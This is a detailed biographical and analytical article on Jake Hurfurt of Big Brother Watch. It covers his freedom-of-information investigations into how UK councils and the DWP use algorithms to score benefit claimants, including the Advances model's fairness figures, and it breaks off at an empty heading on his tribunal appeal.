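# Jake Hurfurt: Career and Investigations at Big Brother Watch

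## Career, role and methods

Jake Hurfurt is Head of Research and Investigations at Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group that opposes surveillance and threats to civil liberties. Before that he was a national newspaper reporter. He is best known for finding out how local councils and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the ministry that runs most UK benefits, use software to score claimants for risk of fraud or error. He gets much of his evidence by requesting documents from public bodies under the Freedom of Information (FOI) Act 2000.

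### Big Brother Watch

Big Brother Watch launched in 2009 and is not affiliated with any political party. Its *Our team* page lists seven staff, with five volunteers at a time. The director, Silkie Carlo, came from Liberty, an older human rights organisation, and works through lobbying, court cases, investigations and public campaigns. The board includes Sir David Davis, a Conservative MP who resigned his seat in 2008 to force a by-election over detention without charge. In August and September, Big Brother Watch (2026) issued press releases on topics including facial recognition on Oxford Street and the London Underground, digital identity checks in pubs and shops, laws on speech, and a planned National Centre for Information Defence.

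One of the group's larger recent campaigns opposed a power for the DWP to make banks check benefit claimants' accounts. The power first appeared in the Conservative government's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which fell when Parliament closed for the 2024 general election. The Labour government revived it in the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill. Under the power, banks search accounts that receive benefits for signs that the holder may not qualify, and report matches to the DWP. Jasleen Chaggar, a legal and policy officer at the group, argued against it in Big Issue's *UK faces another Post Office Horizon scandal*, a title that refers to the faulty accounting software behind hundreds of wrongful convictions of Post Office branch managers. Chaggar's main worry was that, with so many people checked, even a 1% error rate could produce 100,000 wrongful flags.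 That figure assumes checks on about ten million people, and the 1% is an illustration, not a measured rate. The House of Lords had by then added three safeguards: a flag alone must not make anyone a suspect, a senior official must review it before the DWP changes a benefit or opens an investigation, and the independent reviewer of the powers must consider their effect on vulnerable people. Chaggar urged MPs to accept all three, but still held that mass checks on people whom nobody suspects could not be proportionate. Parliament passed the bill in December 2025 with the bank checks in it. Big Brother Watch does not list this campaign among Hurfurt's work.

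### From newspapers to campaigning

Hurfurt spent three years as a news reporter for the Daily Mail and the Mail on Sunday, according to his introduction at a 2025 online event on FOI and artificial intelligence run by the civic technology organisation mySociety. He already held his current title at Big Brother Watch on 20 July 2021. The group does not state his education or the date he joined. At the 2025 event he said he had worked on automated decisions for five years, so he would have started in about 2020 if he was not rounding.

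Big Brother Watch highlights two of his newspaper stories. One is about Theresa May's 2019 dinner with Lubov Chernukhin, whose husband Vladimir had been a senior Russian politician. City AM reported in *Tories enraged after Liz Truss gaffe lifts lid on £130,000 dinner* that Chernukhin paid the Conservative Party £135,000 (the headline rounds it down) to dine with the prime minister and several cabinet ministers. Big Brother Watch credits Hurfurt with exposing the dinner, while City AM attributes the exposure to Liz Truss, one of those ministers, who posted a group photograph from a five-star London hotel on Instagram with the caption "ladies night". Both accounts can be right, because someone still had to recognise Chernukhin in the photograph and know about the payment.

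His other story concerned personal protective equipment (PPE), the masks, gowns and gloves that the government bought in a hurry during the pandemic. Big Brother Watch says the story showed that contracts worth millions of pounds went to "questionable figures", but names neither the figures nor the companies. At a hearing of the Public Accounts Committee (2021) on 24 May, the chair recalled that the committee and the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, had both raised concerns about transparency and about some rushed contracts. Those concerns support the general picture but not Hurfurt's particular findings. The biography in Bradford Literature Festival's *Jake Hurfurt (Big Brother Watch)* also credits him with both stories, but its wording is almost the same as that of his employer's profile, so it adds little independent support.

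### The job

At Big Brother Watch he leads the investigative work, which draws on open-source tools, public records and transparency requests. HuffPost's contributor page *Jennifer Krueckeberg* describes an earlier lead researcher as responsible for the group's FOI reports. The advocacy team uses the findings to press Parliament, and is led by Jack Coulson, who used to run the staff of a party whips' office. Chaggar and Maya Thomas, both legal and policy officers, work on the law. Hurfurt distinguished his own role from policy work at the mySociety event, where he wondered aloud whether the data protection regulator should have powers to inspect suppliers' algorithms, then added, "I'm an investigator, not a policy maker."

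The division of roles is less strict in dealings with the press. Hurfurt was the spokesman when police planned to use live facial recognition (cameras and software that compare passing faces with a watchlist) at protests on 16 May 2026. In a statement published two days before the protests, he said, "A biometric identity check cannot become a prerequisite for free speech" (Big Brother Watch, 2026). He argued that the cameras would deter many people from expressing their views, and that police could already detain anyone who turned violent. Five weeks later, when the Metropolitan Police moved to expand its fixed cameras in London, Coulson gave the group's response (Big Brother Watch, 2026).

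Hurfurt also writes and speaks under his own name. The Bristol Cable published his opinion piece about a police and council database that predicts which children are at risk of harm. He wrote that the database may have wrongly flagged about 90 children as at risk of sexual harm. On 29 June 2025 he appeared at the Bradford Literature Festival with Professor Hassan Ugail and Jared Shurin in a session called "Surveillance States".

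### Why he relies on FOI requests

Hurfurt gave the fullest account of his methods at the mySociety event, starting from a gap in data protection law. People had a right to know when a computer alone made a decision that seriously affected them, but he said public bodies tended to design their systems to fall just short of that threshold. His example was risk-based verification, software that scores applications for housing benefit or council tax support to determine how much proof the council demands. Staff could raise a score in rare circumstances but never lower it. Councils argued that this counted as human involvement and that they therefore did not have to tell applicants. Hurfurt, who stressed that he is not a lawyer, thought a court would have disagreed.

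Someone affected by the decision has to bring the case, and a group such as Big Brother Watch cannot easily do it instead. But an applicant who does not know about the score has no reason to sue over it. Hurfurt called this a Catch-22. He sends freedom of information (FOI) requests because they let an outsider ask about a system without having been scored by it. He expects the problem to get worse under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which in his view guts the old protections and lets a minister exempt whole categories of decision from what remains.

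### How a request proceeds

The Act sets out a route with several stages, and a requester can stop at any of them.

1. **Request.** Anyone may write to a public authority and ask for recorded information, without giving a reason. Many people use WhatDoTheyKnow, a mySociety website that passes on requests and publishes the replies.
2. **Reply.** The authority must answer promptly, and within 20 working days at the latest. It can take longer, within reason, when it has to weigh the public interest in disclosure.
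3. **Exemptions.** The authority may withhold some or all of the information if an exemption applies, and it must name the exemption. It can also refuse a request that would cost too much to answer (the limit is £600 for central government and £450 for most other bodies).
4. **Internal review.** The requester can ask the same authority to look at its decision again.
5. **Complaint.** If the review fails, the requester can complain to the Information Commissioner, the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information, who can order disclosure or uphold the refusal.
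6. **Tribunal.** Either side can appeal against the Commissioner's decision to the First-tier Tribunal, normally within 28 days. A further appeal, on a point of law only, goes to the Upper Tribunal.

Hurfurt has gone as far as the tribunal in a dispute with the DWP over its fraud models. He said the department began citing national security at that stage, an argument he called "complete nonsense".

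The most important exemption in this field is section 31 of the Act, on law enforcement. It covers information whose release would, or would be likely to, prejudice the prevention or detection of crime, among other things. To rely on it, an authority must identify a harm, explain how disclosure would cause it, and show that the risk is real and not hypothetical. It is not enough that a document concerns fraud. The exemption is also qualified, so the authority may withhold the information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

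The argument for keeping a fraud model secret is that someone who knows which details raise a score can change those details on the form. That is a decent reason to hide the variables and their weights, but a much weaker reason to hide an entire data protection impact assessment, in which an organisation sets out the privacy risks of a particular use of personal data and how it will reduce them.

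There is some evidence that the DWP has applied the exemption too broadly. Morgan Currie, a senior lecturer at the University of Edinburgh who also spoke at the mySociety event, and Alli Spring analysed 51 requests to the department about automation and benefit fraud, all taken from WhatDoTheyKnow. Seven succeeded in full and 24 in part. The DWP refused 16, mostly under section 31, and said it did not hold the information requested in the other four. But with one exception, the department released impact assessments only after the requester had complained to the Information Commissioner. Other people who asked for the same documents and did not complain did not receive them.

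Currie and Spring found their 51 requests by keyword search on a single website, so the proportions may not hold for all requests to the DWP. Some of the assessments were so heavily redacted that they showed little beyond the names of the systems. But if the documents could be released after a complaint, it is hard to see why they couldn't be released before one. In practice, the exemption has partly favoured people who can keep pursuing a request, which is easier for a paid investigator than for a claimant with a question.

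### Putting the pieces together

Hurfurt sends the same FOI request to many bodies because a single reply often contains little information. A few dozen councils used risk-based verification, and he asked a similar number for their documents. Each sent a slightly different set, and he used the differences to piece together a detailed account of how the software worked. Currie has her own version of this approach, which she calls the "mosaic" method. She combines other people's FOI replies with documents that are already public.

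It also helps to repeat a request after some years. For *Suspicion by Design*, a Big Brother Watch report on the DWP's models, Hurfurt asked for newer versions of already public documents about a government data matching service. Officials refused, which he takes as a measure of how far openness has declined. Currie found something similar: the DWP released lightly redacted assessments from 2018 until about 2020, and heavily redacted ones after that. Both attribute the change partly to bad publicity. Hurfurt added that newer models are harder to explain than a simple list of characteristics and an output. If publicity is part of the cause, campaigners such as Hurfurt have presumably contributed to the secrecy they complain of, though that is not a reason to have left the systems alone.

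Hurfurt describes much of this work as "fishing expeditions". But Gabriel Geiger, a reporter at Lighthouse Reports who has investigated welfare algorithms across Europe, told the same event that broad requests give governments too many ways to refuse. Geiger starts by asking the press office a few harmless questions, such as the name of the software and whether a private company supplies it. He then sends FOI requests in three tiers, asking first for impact assessments and contracts, then for staff manuals and the variables in the model, and finally for source code and training data. This approach is slower, but if the last request is refused, the reporter still has the documents from the first. It suits an in-depth investigation of one system, while Hurfurt's approach suits a country with hundreds of councils, where the first problem is to learn which of them use a system at all.

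Hurfurt named the Home Office, the DWP and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as the three worst public bodies for withholding information, and was surprised to find the Ministry of Defence the best. Among councils, he rated Bristol the most open, though he had criticised its child-risk database in print.

Freedom of information (FOI) requests cannot obtain information that a public body does not hold. Xantura, which supplied risk-based verification to many councils, told them in its documents that it would not give them the full list of characteristics behind the scores because the list was a trade secret. The councils were subject to FOI law and might have had to disclose the list if they held it. Without it, they could not have explained a high score to an applicant or to Hurfurt. Where a council does hold such material, it can seek to withhold it under section 43 of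 the Freedom of Information Act, which protects trade secrets and commercial interests. Hurfurt accepts that exemption as legitimate and doubts that the public interest would justify putting a firm out of business. He would rather change the rules on what public bodies may buy, so that suppliers cannot sell them decision-making systems without telling them how the systems work.

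## Requests to councils about the scoring of benefit claimants

On 20 July 2021 Big Brother Watch published *Poverty Panopticon*, a report on how councils use software to profile people who claim benefits or live in social housing. The work took nine months, and the group sent more than 2,000 FOI requests covering over 400 local authorities, according to its launch press release, *Councils' "hidden algorithms" profile millions on benefits* (2021). Hurfurt was the group's spokesman at the launch and did much of the research. In *How a police and council database is predicting if your child is*, published the same day, Hurfurt (2021) wrote of "the dozens of local authorities I have investigated". Colleagues may have helped write the report, since the group presents it as its own work.

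According to the report's introduction, reprinted in the blog post *Algorithms & Benefits* on johnmills.wales, the researchers searched public contract records as well as sending FOI requests, and found contracts at councils that had denied using algorithms. Several councils sent identical answers, which made the researchers suspect that a supplier had drafted them. One data company tried to join the group's meeting with a council's FOI officers.

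### Risk-based verification

The best-documented system in Big Brother Watch's *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon* is risk-based verification, which councils could adopt from 2012. A council runs each application through software from a company such as Xantura or the credit reference agency TransUnion. The software compares the application with earlier fraudulent claims. The report lists some of the inputs to Xantura's model: age, sex, council tax band, number of children, whether the applicant has a partner, sick pay, previous claims, and an Office for National Statistics profile of the postcode. The supplier gives each input a secret weight and adds up the results to get a score. Applicants with low scores may only have to send copies of documents, while those with high scores have to produce originals and may get a follow-up call or a home visit.

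The DWP set targets of 25% of claims at medium risk and 20% at high risk, which leaves 55% at low risk. These targets make the score relative, so software that met them would place a fifth of a town's applicants in the high-risk band even if every applicant were honest and accurate.

The DWP also wanted the change to be "cost neutral", so councils had to use the time they saved on low-risk claims to check the others. medConfidential's *Annex 2* (2020), an earlier analysis by a health privacy group, cites council figures in which three-quarters of the checking goes to the high-risk band. A claim in that band therefore gets nearly four times as much scrutiny as it would if the council spread the same effort evenly. Other claimants do benefit, though, because councils used to ask all applicants for original documents.

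Staff could raise a score but never lower it, so even an experienced officer had to act on one that looked too high. Under one Buckinghamshire council's policy, officers needed a manager's approval to raise a score, and the accepted reasons included previous fraud, late reporting of a change, and doubts about the applicant's account. medConfidential found no appeal process.

After the 2021 report, Big Brother Watch published a list of inputs to the model, which included age and sex, and some of Xantura's descriptions of each risk band. The low-risk band leaned towards single men under 25 who were out of work and had little capital, and the high-risk band towards couples aged 35 to 54. Councils maintained that the model was unbiased, while Xantura kept the full list of inputs as a trade secret. The descriptions show that the bands differ by age, but not whether the scores are unfair, which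 depends on how often checks on each group find a real problem. medConfidential suggested pooling the councils' audit data nationally to find out, since a single council has too few cases.

Hurfurt told Oscar Williams of the New Statesman that he had found it hard to locate anyone who knew about their score (Williams, 2021, *It's the poorest in society who are being surveilled*). One housing benefit claimant in Brent asked the council for her data and was "stunned" to learn that the software had rated her medium risk.

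### What the headline figures count

Big Brother Watch launched the report with three large numbers, and the press release's own footnotes explain how it arrived at each.

The first figure, 540,000 benefit applicants with secret fraud scores, is a reasonable estimate of how many people claimed benefits under the system, rather than a count of scores. Big Brother Watch counted the people receiving housing benefit in areas where the council used risk-based verification. But the software scores people when they apply, and some of these recipients may have applied before their council bought it. The figure also leaves out people who received only council tax support, so the group expected the true total to be higher.

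The second figure is 1.6 million people in social housing whose data is used to predict unpaid rent. It comes from marketing material for RentSense, a product of the software company Mobysoft, which had an obvious interest in publishing a large number. The report's introduction describes the 1.6 million as tenancies, not people. A tenancy can cover a whole household, so if Mobysoft's figure was right, the number of people affected could be higher than the press release stated.

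For the third figure, more than 250,000 people profiled for their risk of abuse, homelessness or unemployment, the group added the people in Bristol's database to the housing benefit claimants in six areas that used LIFT, a tool from the company Policy in Practice. Bristol had at least 170,000 people in its database, so it probably supplied about two-thirds of the total. The total excludes Project AXIS, a database in the London borough of Hillingdon for predicting which children might turn to crime, and Xantura's OneView, which predicts debt and homelessness. Two London councils used a Covid version of OneView that Xantura claimed could predict who would break self-isolation rules, using data that included residents' sex lives and whether they owned a dangerous dog.

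The report's introduction puts the share of local authorities using risk-based verification at about one in three. That is hard to reconcile with the press release, which gives the number as just over 50 councils, closer to one in eight of the roughly 400 authorities surveyed.

About 80 councils had used the software four years earlier, but roughly 30 of them had dropped it by 2021. One council told the group that the tool had "yet to realise most of its predicted financial efficiencies". Universal Credit, which the DWP runs, was also replacing housing benefit for people of working age, so councils had fewer new claims to score. Hurfurt told Williams that use had also fallen because the DWP had started to score housing benefit claims centrally. He thought the total number of councils using some form of profiling had stayed about the same, because tools that predict harm were spreading as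 fraud scoring declined.

### The Bristol database

Bristol, which Hurfurt rated the most open council, built its own tool instead of buying one. The council and Avon and Somerset Police combined records from schools, housing, health services and the police in the Think Family Database. Three models used this data to score children from 1 to 100 for their risk of sexual abuse, involvement in crime, or leaving education without work or training. About 450 staff had access.

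The council told Hurfurt that the sexual abuse model had flagged about 450 children and had a precision of around 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct, and Hurfurt's figure of about 90 wrongly flagged children is the remaining 20% of the 450. The estimate is sound if the 80% held for those children. Precision does not measure how many at-risk children the model missed.

Hurfurt also asked about bias. The council replied that race could not feature in the output because it was not an input, and that the results reflected the city's diversity. Hurfurt called this a misunderstanding of indirect bias. The inputs included free school meals, for example, and if one ethnic group receives them more often, its children can get higher scores even though ethnicity is not an input. He is right that this can happen, but he did not have the scores by ethnic group that would show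 whether it had happened in Bristol.

The council stopped using the models for sexual and criminal exploitation in 2023, after staff described them as "not fit for operational use". A joint investigation that included The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* (2026) made this public three years later. Staff had complained mainly that the models missed children they knew to be vulnerable. In one email, a worker reported that recent victims of sexual offences were scoring lower than burglars.

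In *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, Wilding and Burgess traced the decline to a change in the data. The police wanted a single model for all five council areas in the region, but could not agree with the other councils on sharing data. They used police data alone, so the model lost the school and social care records it had relied on. The 80% figure that the council gave Hurfurt may therefore have been accurate at the time. The non-profit Social Finance could not test the models in its outside review because nobody could find the source code or the list of variables.

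In response, councillor Christine Townsend, who chairs Bristol's children's committee, said that analytics had "never replaced professional human judgement or decision-making". The council still uses the model for education and work. The police said they update or turn off models that perform badly. Gary Davies, who had run the project, believed that the database had helped protect children and that staff had never relied on the scores, because they did not understand or value them. If he is right, inaccurate scores did less harm than Hurfurt feared, but the models were also of little use. The Children's Commissioner for England, Dame Rachel de Souza, called the findings "deeply concerning" and asked for national standards and independent oversight.

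### The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative

Hurfurt next investigated the central scoring he had mentioned in 2021. Under the Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative, the DWP scores every housing benefit claim each month and marks the 400,000 with the highest scores nationally. Councils then carry out full case reviews, in which they ask for fresh evidence and recalculate the award. The score predicts whether a claimant's circumstances have changed, not whether they have committed fraud. But anyone who misses the deadline for sending documents, usually a month, can have their benefit suspended and then cancelled.

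In a post titled *Research* on Rightsnet, a forum for welfare advisers, Hurfurt wrote that early data showed far fewer changes than the DWP's pilot had indicated. He asked advisers how the reviews were affecting people. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reported the results after three years.

According to Big Brother Watch, 68% of high-risk cases in the pilot involved an overpayment, but only 34% of the later reviews led to a change in payment. Almost 380,000 reviews led to no change. If those are 66% of the total, councils carried out about 576,000 reviews. At the pilot's rate, 32% of them, or about 184,000, would have led to no change. The difference is about 196,000, which the group rounds to 200,000. This figure is the excess over the number expected from the pilot, not the total number of people the algorithm flagged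 whose payments stayed the same.

The two percentages may not measure quite the same thing. The DWP's *A9/2020* (2020), a circular to councils, reports that 64% of high-risk reviews in the pilot changed a claimant's entitlement. Both pilot figures could be right, since a review can uncover an old overpayment without changing the current award. But the 64% figure is more comparable to a later figure about changes in payment, and using it reduces the excess to about 173,000.

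The DWP reviews a random sample of claims each year, which provides another comparison. Its *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025* (2025) estimates that 17 in 100 housing benefit claims were overpaid and 3 in 100 underpaid, so about 20% of random reviews would find a wrong amount. The comparison is rough, partly because the underpayment figure includes only mistakes by officials.

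| Basis | Reviews that find a change or wrong amount | Reviews out of 576,000 that find none |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, according to Big Brother Watch | 68% | 184,000 |
| Pilot, according to the DWP | 64% | 207,000 |
| Reviews in the first three years | 34% | 380,000 |
| Random check | about 20% | 461,000 |

So the algorithm did better than chance, but only about half as well as the pilot had suggested. Even the 34% may overstate its performance. The DWP's *Appendix A*, a list of answers to councils' questions, lets councils count a review as successful when they end a claim because the claimant did not reply, though some of those claimants may have been entitled to the money.

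There are also innocent explanations for part of the fall. The pilot covered only 16 councils, and its high-risk group may have been narrower than the top 400,000 claims nationally. Repeated reviews should find fewer errors, because councils have already corrected some. The number of reviews may also exceed the number of people, since a council could review the same claim in more than one year.

In its published case for the scheme, the DWP cites the pilot as proof that the model was "a good predictor" of changes. The department also has a reasonable argument on cost. It paid councils £21.43 for each review, so at a success rate of 34% each change cost about £63 to find, including the cost of unsuccessful reviews. The average change in the pilot was £34.04 a week. If later changes were of similar size, most reviews that reduced an award would have saved that much within two weeks. Big Brother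 Watch put the waste at £4.4 million, roughly the cost of the excess reviews alone. Neither calculation includes the time and worry of the claimants who had to prove that their payments were correct.

FOI replies from the councils with the most claimants showed that working-age men faced a disproportionate share of the reviews. Big Brother Watch accepted that this group might be the most likely to have errors, but criticised the DWP for deciding that its use of age and gender was unlikely to disadvantage any group.

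The scheme continues, but the score matters much less. By 2025 most working-age claimants had moved to Universal Credit, leaving mainly pensioners on housing benefit. The DWP's *A7/2025 Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative* (2025) funded 368,104 reviews of pension-age claims for the year to March 2026 and told councils to use local knowledge, as they no longer had to follow the order of the risk scores. The department said it changed the rule because the mix of claimants had changed, not because the model was faulty. Pension-age claims remain the target in 2026/27, according to Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy*, which assures claimants that being selected does not mean the council suspects them.

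### The complaint and the call for a register

When *Poverty Panopticon* came out, Big Brother Watch complained to the Information Commissioner and asked for an urgent inquiry into algorithms that affect poor people. In January 2023 the Commissioner's office announced that an inquiry into the use of algorithms in the benefits system had found no evidence of harm or financial loss to claimants. The office understood that staff were meaningfully involved before any final decision on entitlement. This was a serious setback for the group's case, but it does not quite settle the argument over risk-based verification, because the score takes effect before the entitlement decision, when the council decides how much proof to ask for.

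The group also wanted a public register of the algorithms that public bodies use in decisions, and asked these bodies to assess how predictive tools would affect privacy and equality before using them. Hurfurt told Williams that councils relied on "quite dodgy justifications", which a register would at least let people challenge. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who had chaired the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence, supported the idea.

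In November 2021 the government published a standard form for describing algorithmic tools, now called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, and it publishes the completed records online. In 2024 it made the standard compulsory for central government departments but not for councils, so the requirement did not cover the systems that Hurfurt's survey focused on. It did apply to the DWP, but in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, Big Brother Watch accused the department of withholding or heavily redacting the documents that would show how its models affect claimants.

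## Internal documents and a tribunal case on the DWP's fraud models

Big Brother Watch made that accusation in July 2025 in *Suspicion by Design*, a report with Hurfurt as lead author. The report relies largely on the DWP's internal fairness analyses and data protection impact assessments, which the department had released, often heavily redacted, after FOI requests. It also draws extensively on Currie and Spring's study of 51 such requests, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Automating Universal Credit research cited in major reports*.

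Its main subject is the Advances model, which scores requests for early payments of Universal Credit. Big Brother Watch estimated that the model had profiled about a million people in a year. The group described "consistent, statistically significant bias" in the results of this model and several pilot tools, with disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness. A statistically significant difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it can still be small or have a fair cause. Hurfurt called on the department to pause any model with unexplained disparities and to disclose more about how its tools work. On 17 July the DWP published a fairness assessment of the Advances model, with enough figures to check much of what he had said.

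### The Advances model

New claimants can wait up to six weeks for their first Universal Credit payment. In the meantime, they can ask for an advance to cover their bills and repay it from later payments. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, traces the model to the DWP's decision to let people apply for advances online. The National Audit Office found that the department received 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims, worth between £98 million and £147 million, in the first year and a half.

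The DWP told one FOI requester that the model went live in May 2022, though Trendall dates it to 2021. Staff trained it on past requests whose outcomes they knew. It estimates the probability that a new request is fraudulent, and the riskiest requests go to an official, who decides whether to pay. Officials also receive a random sample of requests that the model rated low risk. They do not see a score or learn that the model sent them the case. This is a better safeguard than councils had under risk-based verification.

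### How the DWP measures fairness

The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), as the fairness assessment is titled, covers the year to March 2025 and compares groups of claimants on two measures. "Risking disparity" concerns how often the model flags a group: the number of flagged requests divided by the number it scored. "Outcome disparity" concerns how often those flags prove right, which the DWP defines as the number of flagged requests that staff refused divided by the number flagged. For each measure, the department calculates a relative likelihood:

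relative likelihood = rate in the group ÷ rate in the comparison group

The comparison group is the one with the most requests, which for age is people aged 35 to 44. A result of 1 means both groups have the same rate. The DWP calls a disparity "notable" if the result is below 0.80 or above 1.25, a convention called the four-fifths rule.

| Group | Compared with | How often flagged | How often flags prove right |
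|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

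People aged 66 and over make up only 0.1% of the data, so their figure of 49.24 is less alarming than it looks. They are also an unusual group, because they can get Universal Credit only through a partner or by moving from tax credits. The figures for people aged 55 to 65 are more reliable.

The DWP publishes the ratios without the rates behind them, so this example uses invented starting figures. If the model flags 10 in every 1,000 requests from people aged 35 to 44, and staff refuse half of those, five people get their advance after a needless check. Among people aged 55 to 65, the model flags 28 in 1,000 (10 × 2.80), and staff refuse 29% of them (50% × 0.58), or about eight. The other 20 get their advance after a needless check, four times as many as in the younger group. The multiple would be smaller if staff refused less than half of the younger group's flagged requests, but it could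 not fall below 2.8.

*Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) quotes a 2023 National Audit Office report on early tests, which gave a reason to expect older claimants to be flagged somewhat more often. Fraudsters tend to give an age over 25 because the benefit is then worth more. That does not explain the result for people aged 55 to 65. If fraudsters were posing as people of that age, the flags should be correct more often, but they are correct much less often.

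The DWP treats an outcome as "good" when the rate at which the model flags a group and the share of those flags that are right move in the same direction. By that test, the results for the youngest claimants are reasonable, because the model flags them more often and is right more often. But the test doesn't account for how large each difference is. The model flags couples only slightly less often than single people, yet its flags on couples are right about a quarter as often. The department counts this as consistent because both ratios are below 1, but the model seems to flag far too many couples.

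The model flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, but its flags were about equally accurate for both groups, so a flag was as good a reason to check a foreign claimant as a British one. Honest foreign applicants still faced more than twice as many needless checks in proportion to their numbers. A flag counted as accurate if an official refused the advance, so any prejudice among officials would make the model seem more accurate than it was.

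### The DWP's case for keeping the model

The DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination or unfair treatment. It argued that it could neither ignore fraud nor demand full evidence from every applicant before paying an advance. Staff make every decision, and applicants who are refused an advance can apply again. A refusal does not automatically end their Universal Credit claim.

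The department also reported that the model was 2.9 times as effective at finding fraudulent requests as a random sample, which it built by combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". Presumably this means the DWP took the same percentage of each group, which would make the sample representative of all requests. If half the sample had come from each group, the ratio could not have exceeded two.

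Even if the model finds three times as many bad requests as a random sample, most of its flags could still be wrong. The department put fraud and error on advances at no more than £60 million out of £800 million in 2024–25, or 7.5%. If staff refused that share of a random sample, about 22% of the model's flags would be right, and nearly four in five people it flagged would get their money after a check. This is a rough guide, since the DWP's estimate measures the value of fraud and error, not the number of requests.

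Those people waited a median of one day for their advance, while people whom no fraud control had flagged received theirs the same day. One day is a short delay for most applicants, but the median does not show how long the longest waits were, and applicants ask for this loan because they cannot wait for their first payment.

Despite its overall conclusion, the DWP admitted that for some age groups the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect". It promised to retrain the model to reduce the inconsistencies by age and nationality, then test it again. It did not pause the model in the meantime, although Hurfurt had asked it to.

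### Evidence from 2026

The financial case for the model has since weakened. Trendall reported in April 2026 that Sir Peter Schofield, the DWP's permanent secretary, had told MPs the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years. In that time, staff had refused about 7,000 requests that it flagged. Schofield credited the department's wider controls with preventing much more fraud indirectly. The DWP did not answer when asked whether the savings exceeded the cost of building and running the model.

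Trendall expected an "effectiveness assessment" later in the year to include details of the retraining. The DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) is about that assessment. It is dated 10 July, and the Public Accounts Committee published it on 3 September.

In August the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK, closed its own inquiry. Its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that staff visited the DWP and saw classified information, which satisfied them that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor in the model and that the safeguards were effective. Their access makes the finding on nationality worth taking seriously. It rules out the simplest explanation for the 2.27 figure but does not provide another. A model can produce different results for foreign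 claimants without using nationality as an input, and Hurfurt made the same point about race in Bristol.

In October a Conservative MP, Ben Spencer, asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. In its reply, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the DWP said it did not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That may be correct, since the Advances model sends requests to officials who decide on payment, but the answer also allowed the department to give none of the figures Spencer had asked for.

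### Nationality, couples and illness

The Equality Act 2010 lists nine protected characteristics, including age, race, disability, and marriage and civil partnership. Age was the only one the DWP could measure directly. Universal Credit claimants can answer optional questions about the others, but fewer than 70% of those the model flagged did so, which the department considered too low to be reliable. Amnesty International told MPs that the DWP might have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

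Big Brother Watch described nationality as a proxy for ethnicity, relationship status as a proxy for marital status, and reported illness as a proxy for disability. The DWP rejects all three comparisons. It is right about relationship status, because couples who live together can claim Universal Credit jointly without being married or in a civil partnership.

Both sides are partly right about illness. The DWP asks claimants whether they have "any disabilities, illnesses, or ongoing conditions". Someone can truthfully answer yes without meeting the legal definition of disability, but most people who do meet it should answer yes, so the answers are a useful but imprecise guide to disability. They do not help Hurfurt's case much, because in 2024–25 the model flagged people who reported an illness only about a third as often as those who did not. But its flags on those reporting an illness were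 less accurate, so it may still have flagged too many of them.

The DWP wrote that the Act mentions nationality but does not make it a protected characteristic. This is misleading, because section 9 of the Act defines race to include nationality. A disparity between UK and non-UK nationals is therefore relevant to race discrimination, even if it reveals little about ethnicity. Such a disparity can still be lawful if the public body shows that the practice causing it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as preventing fraud. The small direct savings make proportionality harder to show.

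### Models in use and Targeted Case Review

The number of models in use depends partly on how one counts trials. In its online feature on the welfare system, Big Brother Watch said the DWP had "rolled out" models to detect undeclared savings, long stays abroad, incorrect housing costs and undisclosed partners. The DWP's fairness assessment describes the Advances model as the only machine learning model "deployed at scale into live service".

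Currie and Spring found evidence of at least five models, four of which were in pilots when people asked about them. Those four were meant to detect undisclosed partners, incorrect self-employed earnings, incorrect housing costs and undeclared capital. The press release for *Suspicion by Design* also mentions pilots and models in development. The DWP's figure is therefore the better count of models in full-scale use in July 2025, though its wording does not rule out trials that affect real claimants.

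Targeted Case Review, a separate scheme, checks Universal Credit claims already in payment. The DWP selects claims that might be wrong and asks the claimants for evidence. Big Brother Watch expected the scheme to reach more than two million people by the end of the decade, and criticised the department for not explaining how it chose them. One man told the group that the demands had put him under serious "psychological strain".

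This scheme used automation, but the DWP told an FOI requester in 2023 that the scheme did not use a model or machine learning, so figures about bias in the Advances model do not apply to it. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) provides some independent support for the complaint about poor explanations. It reports interviews with 22 people who had been through a review and found that their accounts raised significant questions about fair process. The sample is too small to show how common bad experiences are among so many claimants.

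The distinction between automation and machine learning may not last. On 19 November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the department was testing an AI model to choose claims for Targeted Case Review. The DWP said staff would still make all the decisions.

### Hurfurt's appeal

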